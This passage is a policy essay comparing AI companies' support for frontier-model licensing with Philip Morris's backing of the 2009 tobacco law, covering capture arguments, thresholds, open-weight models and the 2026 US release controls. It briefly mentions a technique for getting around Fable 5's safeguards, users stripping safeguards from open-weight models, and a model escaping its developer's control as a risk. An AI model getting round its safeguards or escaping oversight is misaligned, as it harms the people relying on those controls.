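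The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). If nobody acted, the developer could release the model. The draft therefore requires testing and creates a narrow power to block models, but it does not require a licence. Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its framework, so the framework should probably be read the same way. Of the company proposals described here, only those of 2023 amount to licensing.

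The draft would also preempt some state AI laws. In June 2025 Amodei had argued in the New York Times against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, because he thought a patchwork of state rules would be better than none. The two positions are compatible, since the ban would have come with no federal rules, but preemption was also the condition Philip Morris pressed hardest.

Safety advocates reacted badly to the draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thought it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, and could block stronger rules later. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the technology critic Brian Merchant rejected the most generous reading of the bill and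 called it a bad joke. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

AI companies also have a motive for these proposals that has little to do with competitors. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration improvised controls on the release of individual models. Executives who had backed the administration's deregulation agenda complained that this was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to Politico reporting cited in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). A company facing unpredictable intervention has good reason to prefer a statute that limits it. Philip Morris made a similar calculation when it feared that the FDA could ban cigarettes under existing law.

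### Who actually cites Philip Morris

Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, makes the tobacco comparison most directly. In the Washington Examiner in May 2023, he responded to Altman's testimony by listing companies and trade groups that had asked for regulation. His examples included Allstate, Goldman Sachs, the former head of H&R Block, and Uber, which lobbied for stricter rules on ride-sharing apps in 2020. He mentioned Philip Morris in one sentence near the end, writing only that it had supported stricter regulation of tobacco. He did not discuss the 2009 Act's provisions or effects.

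A few days later, he explained the mechanism in the Washington Examiner article *Four reasons why the OpenAI CEO would lobby for more regulation*, which mentions tobacco only in passing. His first reason is that compliance costs keep out small firms. The second is that large companies help write the rules and then hire the officials who wrote them. The third is that executives gain personally from being close to power, even when their company doesn't benefit. The fourth, which he called "the confidence game", is that regulation reassures customers and investors that a product is safe. He gave Mattel's lobbying for toy safety rules as an example.

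The last of Carney's reasons comes closest to the concern with reputation in Philip Morris's own files, although critics of AI companies talk far more about barriers to entry. If the tobacco case is a warning about AI companies' motives, the warning is that they may want a government stamp of approval.

Carney returned to the subject in September 2026 with *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*. A week later, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants, but it's still regulatory robbery*, he argued that "capture" is the wrong word because it suggests that an industry takes over rules somebody else made to restrain it. In his view, big business is "the father of the regulations" on AI, so it already controls them and has no need to capture them.

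Erick Erickson, another conservative columnist, used the older idea that month. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), he described companies that cannot repeal a law and so take control of its enforcers. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Philip Morris fits Carney's version better, but health groups also took part in the negotiations, so the company was at most one of the law's creators.

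According to TUN's *Study*, research led by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin compares the influence tactics of large AI companies with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The comparison is about how companies resist regulation, and has little bearing on why Philip Morris asked to be regulated.

### The general argument

Most critics of the AI companies make their case without relying on Philip Morris. Bruce Yandle applied his own bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI in 2024. He accepted that Altman's appeal might be altruistic, but thought it also showed "his hand as a potential bootlegger", because OpenAI would help to set standards that everyone else had to meet. He was especially worried about regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under an agency's supervision. Competitors in a sandbox could learn what the others were developing, and might behave like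 a cartel. As a historical parallel, he cited Elizabeth I, who gave printing rights to a member of the printers' guild to try to control what people published.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had borrowed Yandle's terms in a June 2023 essay that used Prohibition as its example. He cast AI executives as bootleggers who would profit from a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which would face any such barrier.

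In *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation*, published in The Dispatch, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute objected to the idea that lawmakers should regulate AI because industry leaders ask for it, though he conceded that Altman might be sincere. The second half of the essay, on the Cato Institute's site, cites several studies of regulation and firm size. Singla attributes 31 to 37 percent of the rise in large American companies' market power over recent decades to increased regulation, and found that large firms oppose regulation in general but push for rules that hurt small firms more. Bailey and Thomas found fewer new firms in more heavily regulated industries between 1998 and 2011. These results are averages across very different rules, so they give reason to be suspicious of AI licensing but don't show what any particular bill would do.

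The argument is most persuasive when it grants that sincerity. A leading developer can believe that its technology is dangerous and still end up with rules that suit it. Legislators need technical advice, and leading companies employ many of the people who can give it. The resulting standards will tend to resemble what those companies already do, and newcomers will have to follow the same procedures before they have comparable revenue. OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. In 2023 it offered to help design a licensing agency, and a year later it opposed SB 1047, whose burden would have fallen on OpenAI and a few similar companies.

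### Charges and replies

Altman addressed the point about small firms from the start, telling senators in 2023 that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, or to impose burdens that a company like OpenAI could bear and a smaller one could not. His capability threshold would have exempted most developers. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024), the editor in chief of Reason, reports that Altman later called the worry about capture a "transparently, intellectually dishonest response". She replied that a handful of companies with billions invested and a large head start would still benefit from rules written with their input. She is right that an exemption for small firms does not answer this, because it leaves open who writes the rules for firms that grow.

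In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known charge against Anthropic, that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner repeated his words approvingly in May 2026. Amodei replied in October 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a reasonable point about start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't apply to companies that want to train competing models.

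The dispute resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. The remark is weak evidence because it is second-hand.

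Amodei replied to the wider charge in a post on X. He thought it too simple to treat all regulation either as capture or as a check on corporate power, since the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models. He also wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models", which anyone can download and run, while dealing with their particular risks.

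The exemptions are real, as SB 53's revenue threshold shows, and Sacks's reply raised a different objection. He compared any agency to the government offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Delay did become a serious problem with the FDA's review of tobacco products. But queues for approval come with licensing, and Anthropic's later draft would let a developer release a model without waiting for an answer. Kahn observed that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which large chains probably find easier to follow.

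Sacks is an investor as well as a former official, and has political reasons to defend the administration's hands-off policy. Lincicome, Yandle and Mangu-Ward write for libertarian institutions that distrust most regulation, whoever asks for it. On the other side, Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $65 billion by August 2026, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also spent $10 million supporting a state legislator for a Manhattan congressional seat, while OpenAI's backers tried to defeat the same candidate, in what Fortune called a $27 million proxy war. If the leading companies were jointly using regulation to exclude everyone else, they would have had little reason to fight each other over regulation.

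Critics on the left want strict rules that the companies do not write. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (September 2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The tobacco bill divided its opponents in much the same way. Sacks's charge against Anthropic resembles R.J. Reynolds's complaint about Marlboro, and Hashim's resembles the complaint of public health advocates who thought the bill was too soft on the whole industry.

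### The antitrust waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, so that competing AI companies could discuss safety without breaking the law. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Erickson told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" in his column, which also ran in The Patriot Post as *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

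On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. American courts generally want more evidence of an agreement than competitors taking the same public position, so the plaintiffs will probably need to show private coordination.

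In their lawsuit, the subscribers accuse the leading AI companies of holding back together at their customers' expense, whereas the tobacco analogy is about gaining an advantage over rivals. A general slowdown might even help smaller developers catch up. A waiver limited to safety research would raise less concern than one that let competitors agree on when to release their models.

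## How far the tobacco mechanism carries over to AI licensing

The 2009 Act could protect Philip Morris because cigarettes change slowly, smokers stay loyal to their brands and the law exempted products already on sale. Most of these conditions don't hold for AI models, so a licence wouldn't protect a leading AI developer in the same way, although it could still shut out some competitors, especially the makers of open-weight models.

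### Compliance costs

A licence's fixed costs keep competitors out only if they are large compared with a competitor's other costs. At the frontier, the largest of those other costs is training the model. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an economist at an American think tank who said in early 2024 that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

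No American statute requires an AI licence, so there is no actual compliance cost to compare with that figure, but the effort spent on testing allows a rough estimate. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the company, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At $1,000 an hour, 10,000 hours of such work would cost $10 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete licence application costs twice that.

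| Illustrative figures | Small developer | Mid-sized developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training run | $10 million | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $200 million | $20 billion |
| $20 million licence as share of training cost | 200% | 13% | 2% |
| Pays if the rule covers training runs above $100 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pays if the rule covers revenue above $500 million | No | No | Yes |

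Without a threshold, the licence would ruin small developers and barely affect the largest. A threshold of $100 million in training costs limits the burden, because no covered developer would pay more than 20% of its training cost for the licence. A revenue threshold would also exempt mid-sized developers, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders, but it would exempt a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and no sales as well.

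Thresholds also go out of date. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This is a particular problem if the threshold is measured in computing operations. If the price of computing halves, a training run at the threshold costs $50 million instead of $100 million, and the $20 million licence rises from 20% to 40% of that cost. A threshold in dollars avoids this, but it exempts increasingly capable models as training gets cheaper.

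Ball would regulate companies rather than models, partly because many existing thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It says lawmakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

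Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If a model that brought in a tenth of Anthropic's $65 billion annual revenue had to wait a week, the company would lose up to $125 million, about six times the cost of the licence in the table. A start-up would lose less money, but it might go out of business while waiting if the delayed model were its only product.

### Exemptions for existing models

A licensing law could exempt every model released before a set date, as the 2009 Act did for cigarettes. The exemption would be worth little because AI models lose their competitive advantage within months, whereas a Marlboro from 2007 still competes with new cigarettes. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an example of what rival models could do, and two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6.

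Developers also keep changing their models after release. Ball noted in 2025 that they were updating models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, almost weekly. The tobacco rule treats a product as new if one ingredient changes, so a similar rule for AI would require a separate review of each update. A developer could keep its exemption only by leaving its model unchanged while competitors improved theirs.

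An AI version of the tobacco law's "substantial equivalence" route would help established developers more than newcomers. A regulator would need a quick way to approve minor updates, and the obvious one is to check whether the new version closely resembles a model it has already licensed. A company with several licensed models could use this route often, while a newcomer with a different design would face a full review.

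Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, explains how such a rule might affect the technology itself. The first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later companies copy that approach so that nobody can turn the rules against them, and better designs may go untried. The argument is theoretical and has no AI example behind it, but this danger is more plausible than a cut-off date.

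### Frozen market positions

Marlboro's share of the cigarette market hardly moved for most of the decade after 2009, so a rule that froze the market would have suited Philip Morris. AI models lose their positions much sooner. The frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues listed in March 2025 came from eight companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Tencent and xAI, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The leading companies have changed less. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, and all three had models on the 2025 list. A licence for a company would therefore protect it for longer than a licence for a single model, which is a drawback of Ball's preference for regulating companies.

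Licensing review would preserve a leader's lead if rivals had to wait as long as the leader, and extend it only if they had to wait longer. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and review takes two months. If both companies need a licence, the lead stays at three months. If only the leader's model is capable enough to need one, the lead shrinks to one month. If the regulator knows the leader well and clears its model in one month, but takes four months to clear the newcomer's, the lead grows to six months.

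### The 2026 release controls

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration introduced something close to licensing, and the first companies it hurt were industry leaders. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The White House then prepared an order on testing frontier models but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. One objection to the draft was that voluntary review could become licensing. Twelve days after the cancellation, President Trump signed a version that gave the government less early access than the 90 days originally planned. The order, dated 2 June, stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

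On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported. The government did not detail its security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

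On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Altman called this "bad news". The company added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice. Each company was free to sell again within three weeks, and neither had written the controls, so a statute negotiated with the industry might treat leaders better. But leaders usually release the most capable models first, and those are the most likely to alarm a government, so a rule requiring permission can hurt a leader more than its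 followers. RANE thought Chinese developers might benefit.

The controls also created a risk of favouritism. Customers could still use GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was unavailable. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could block one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the ban was part of a long feud over military uses of Anthropic's models. If so, officials were using regulation against a company they disliked, which is almost the reverse of regulatory capture.

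Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position serves the interests of a company that had just lost two products. But the ban can't have prompted it, because Amodei had called for binding regulation two days earlier.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

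Open-weight models could fare as badly under an AI licence as e-cigarettes did under the 2009 Act if the licence required developers to keep control of a model after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor for illicit requests and refuse them. Ball explains that once anyone can download the model, monitoring is often infeasible and users can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. If the law required safeguards that users could not remove, an open-weight developer could not comply however much it spent, and companies selling access to closed models would lose a cheap competitor.

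The tobacco analogy is closest here, but it does not settle what the rule should be. The complaint about e-cigarettes was that the FDA kept a probably less harmful product away from smokers. An open-weight model is not safer than an equally capable closed one, and may be more dangerous because nobody can recall it. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change. If it does, a rule that helps closed-model companies might also be the one that safety requires.

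A strict rule might also fail, as the FDA's did when unlicensed vapes filled the market. Foreign developers could publish their models without an American agency's approval, and users could copy them. Open-weight developers also wouldn't necessarily lose the political argument. Wei and colleagues heard that companies had pressed the European Union to define an exemption for open-source models broadly. A threshold set at the frontier would also leave out any open model some way behind it.

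### Dependence on company knowledge

An agency can't license AI models unless it can tell which ones are dangerous, and the developers know far more about that than anyone else. Ball argues that regulators in that position find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee, even without corruption. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", where they have the best information. The same staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do. They would then spend little on compliance, while their competitors would have to catch up.

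The American government was poorly prepared to run its own controls in 2026. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. A year earlier, Ball had described the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls as short of money and reliant on old computer systems. More money would help, but it did not prevent the FDA's backlog. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to recruit able staff.

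Waiting until officials understand the technology is also risky. In Callander's account, regulators learn about a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it, and the industry gains political power in the meantime. By the time regulators know which rules are needed, they may be too weak to impose them. He suggests giving authority to a dedicated agency early, but acknowledges that the industry could capture that agency too.

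### Weak rules or excessive ones

Research on AI companies' influence points more often to rules that are too weak for everyone than to rules that are too strict for those companies' competitors. Critics who cite Philip Morris usually fear the latter.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important channel of influence. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in nine, and the social or intellectual status of company figures and influence over the media in seven each.

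Most of the experts feared that this influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them said that AI companies were not yet seeking regulatory barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer applies. The sample was small and not random, and most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

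Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They took 25 from their own collection of articles on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025. Two researchers read each article separately and marked any of 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers or disregard of existing law. They chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. After resolving their differences by discussion, they counted 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

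This kind of coding can show which tactics and arguments reporters describe and which tend to appear together, but not how often companies succeed. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. The choice of articles also matters a great deal, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The list of mechanisms has no separate entry for asking for strict rules to burden competitors, so the study was unlikely to find much of what the tobacco analogy predicts.

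Neither study rules out a Philip Morris strategy. But the phone calls before the cancelled signing fit the pattern the studies describe, as does Ball's observation that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. An AI company that wants to use regulation for its own benefit will probably find it easier to weaken a rule than to design one that only its rivals struggle to meet.

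### Harm, rivals and motive

The harm from cigarettes was beyond doubt when Congress debated the tobacco bill. The worst harms that AI licensing is meant to prevent are still forecasts, although models have already broken into real computer systems. This uncertainty makes capture easier in one respect, because an AI regulator has to judge, often with the developer's help, whether a test result points to a future disaster, whereas a tobacco regulator can count smokers. The forecasts may still be right, and a government that waits for proof of a catastrophe will act too late to prevent it.

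The opposition also differs. Philip Morris's largest competitors fought the tobacco bill, whereas the heads of the three leading AI companies broadly agree on regulation, and the objections come from investors in smaller ones. If the rules these leaders want create a barrier, it will probably protect several large companies from everyone else rather than give one of them a lead as large as Marlboro's.

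Evidence of motive is also much thinner for AI. Outsiders have no archive of AI companies' documents comparable to the tobacco files, so they must infer motives from public statements, leaked drafts and lobbying. Philip Morris's files held less about competition than its critics might have expected, so confident claims about AI executives' private motives deserve some suspicion.

### Rules with self-interested backers

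Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company can lobby for a rule and profit from it without this being capture, as long as the rule serves the public. Restricting cigarette marketing to children was no less useful because Philip Morris supported it. Legislators should ask whether a rule prevents enough harm to justify its costs, including any loss of competition.

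A backer's interests are still a good guide to which clauses need checking. Philip Morris was ready to block a bill over preemption. Legislators could learn a lot about an AI company by finding out which clause would make it abandon its own proposal. This matters most on technical questions, where legislators may have to take the company's word.

Careful drafting can also make a licence less useful to established companies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, recommends scaling requirements to a developer's capabilities and reach, and moving the thresholds over time so that developers can't plan around them. He would also offer grants to academic and non-profit developers, free compliance tools, and regulatory sandboxes for start-ups, although Yandle feared that sandboxes would encourage cartels. To limit the industry's influence over the regulator, Mehta proposes in-house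 technical experts, a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, and disclosure of private meetings. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

The FDA's experience suggests some further precautions. An AI law could avoid exemptions based on release dates and judge updates by what they enable a model to do rather than by their resemblance to a licensed model. The agency could publish its decisions and waiting times for each company, which would reveal favouritism that the FDA's combined totals can't show. The FDA's 180-day limit did not prevent long delays, so an AI law needs to specify what happens when the agency misses a deadline. It could let the developer release its model, but that would be reckless for the most dangerous models.

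Protecting against political favouritism also requires limits on the government. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to overturn it. Mehta adds sunset clauses, which would end the regulator's powers unless Congress renewed them.

Ball proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies, instead of a single government regulator, to certify developers that volunteer for oversight. Competition would make it harder for one company to control the rules, but developers might look for the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards against this. Developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Philip Morris also wanted protection from lawsuits, so legislators should examine this part of the plan closely.
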